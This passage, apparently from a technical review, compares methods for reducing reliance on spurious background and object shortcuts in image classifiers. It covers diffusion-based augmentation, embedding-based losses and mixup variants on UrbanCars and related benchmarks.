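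These scores are not comparable with those of the ResNet-50 models above, because CLIP provides different features. The test groups are also small, as the published scores for single runs are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests 62 images in each group. Since the UrbanCars validation set is balanced, choosing the thresholds on it uses information that a random sample of the training data would not provide.

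The assumption could fail when two classes look alike. A large hatchback and a small van might have similar embeddings even in front of different scenes. Pushing those embeddings apart would reward the map for exaggerating the differences between the scenes.

Mertia and colleagues also tested PRISM, which uses a language model to name likely spurious attributes, then removes them from the embeddings. It scored 3.2% in the worst group, far below the uncorrected classifier's 38.7%. Even when PRISM was given the true attributes, it scored only 17.7%. The text-derived directions for background and object overlap heavily (cosine similarity 0.58), which may explain why removing them leaves part of one shortcut behind or damages useful information.

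### Generating the missing images

An image generator can add new cars to the rarest UrbanCars groups, which weighting and mixing cannot do. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, propose DDB, which replaces the main object in an image and leaves the rest unchanged. It learns a text token for each class, finds the object with a segmentation model and uses a diffusion model to replace it with an object of the other class. It then uses an ERM model's predictions to discard poor results and retrains that model on the enlarged dataset.

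In principle, this approach can handle several shortcuts at once. If the program repainted the car in a typical urban image as a country car, the street and the fire hydrant would both conflict with the new label. The 3,610 typical images in each class could supply thousands of examples of this kind, the rarest, and the user wouldn't need to label either attribute. But the user must be able to identify the core feature, and DDB assumes that the images with the lowest loss follow the shortcut.

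In the comparison published by Luo and colleagues, DDB has a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds and 85.8% on CelebA. Each score accounts for only one labelled attribute. Yazdan Parast and colleagues point out that blond hair in CelebA goes with long hair as well as with being female, but a score for groups defined by gender doesn't measure reliance on hair length.

Luo and colleagues' method, SAGE, makes a weaker assumption about the images. It clusters the CLIP embeddings within each class and fine-tunes a diffusion model to generate images for each cluster. It then adds images for the rare clusters and retrains the last layer on a generated set that covers the clusters evenly. A cluster could capture a combination of attributes, but it could equally capture a pose or the lighting.

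SAGE reached 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, again with one labelled attribute each. The comparison includes DISC, which uses a bank of concepts to find spurious attributes and mixup to balance them across classes, but not ordinary mixup or LISA. DISC scored 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.5% on MetaShift. Balance again seems to matter more than new images. On Waterbirds, adding the generated training images to ERM raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, whereas retraining the last layer on the balanced generated set raised it to as much as 88.6%.

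### Embeddings and generative classifiers

SCER, from Park and colleagues, changes the loss rather than the data. It penalises a classifier for aligning with the average difference between domains and rewards it for aligning with the average difference between classes. The image datasets in its main comparison each have one spurious attribute. SCER beats LISA, the mixup baseline, by 2.6 points on MetaShift (86.7% against 84.1%) and by 0.4 points on Colored MNIST.

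With two attributes, a penalty based on a single average direction could miss a classifier that uses both. If the average difference between domains is (1, 1) in background and object, the penalty is zero for a classifier with weights (1, −1), because the weights are at right angles to that difference. SCER's separate loss for the worst group might still penalise this classifier, but only if the group labels include both attributes.

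*HSFM* (2026), which also works with image embeddings, uses a version of CelebA with two minority groups instead of one. Gender is still the only spurious attribute that defines the groups, so this does not test two shortcuts.

A generative classifier learns how probable an image is under each class and picks the class that makes the image most probable. It has to model the car as well as the scene, which might stop it from ignoring the car.

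The two-valued example shows how much this would help. The background and the object are each right in 95% of cases, so each favours one class by 19 to 1. The core feature is right in 90%, so it favours a class by 9 to 1. When both attributes mislead, together they favour the wrong class by 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, while the core feature favours the right class by only 9 to 1. To outweigh them, the core feature would have to be right in more than 99.7% of cases, compared with 95% if there were only one shortcut. A car fills many pixels and may provide evidence that strong, but the UrbanCars comparisons described here don't include a generative classifier.

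### Three ways to adapt mixup

LISA with pairs chosen over both attributes is the only one of these adaptations that the experiments above test with two labelled shortcuts. Its weakness is the constant reuse of a few images. Two other designs would spread the load:

- Alternate the attribute. Choose partners by background in one batch and by object in the next, ignoring the other attribute each time.
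- Balance first and mix afterwards. Draw all eight groups equally often, then mix random pairs within each class.

The table applies all three to the linear example, with λ drawn as in LISA. The third column gives estimates of how often each of the ten rarest images per class in UrbanCars would appear in an epoch. The predictions are derived, not experimental results.

| Design | Least-squares prediction | Uses of each rarest image | Accuracy when both conflict |
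|---|---|---|---|
| Partner differs in both attributes, same class | 0.93c | about 360 | 90% |
| Alternating, same class | 0.57c + 0.44a + 0.44b | about 20 | 0% |
| Alternating, different class | 0.43c + 0.09a + 0.09b | about 20 | 90% |
| Balanced groups, then same-class mixing | 0.93c | about 200 | 90% |

Alternation works when the mixed pairs come from different classes but fails when they come from the same class. Blending two urban cars with opposite backgrounds shrinks the background attribute towards zero, so training on those batches does little to reduce the model's reliance on it. Blending an urban and a country car on the *same* background keeps the attribute at full strength while the label varies, which pushes the model to rely on it less. Without mixing, alternation would also work with same-class pairs, giving the prediction 0.64c + 0.22a + 0.22b.

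Alternating different-class pairs therefore looks like the most data-efficient design when the rarest group is tiny, because a typical image would have 200 possible partners in each batch instead of 10. *GRIT* (2025) uses a related idea without mixup. It edits UrbanCars images to make pairs that differ only in background or only in object, so each pair isolates one shortcut and the method needs no rare cars.

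The closest evidence for balanced sampling with same-class mixing comes from data without two labelled shortcuts. Teney and colleagues got their best result on the Yearbook portraits by sampling the classes equally and mixing within each class. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, upweighting combined with mixing inside each group came within about three points of LISA on all four datasets. Balanced sampling with same-class mixing is easy to add to a training program that already balances its groups. On UrbanCars, about 44% of the blends it produces would contain one of the rarest images, compared with about 90% under LISA's strict rule.

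If there are no labels, the similar pairs that Mertia and colleagues found could serve as mixup partners. SelecMix already selects the most similar image of a different class, but it uses a biased model's embeddings, which may represent only one of the shortcuts. A pretrained encoder might find partners that share both shortcuts. Only about half of the selected pairs in the UrbanCars sample did, so the blends would still correct some shortcuts one at a time. The least-squares result for alternating different-class pairs suggests that this could be enough.
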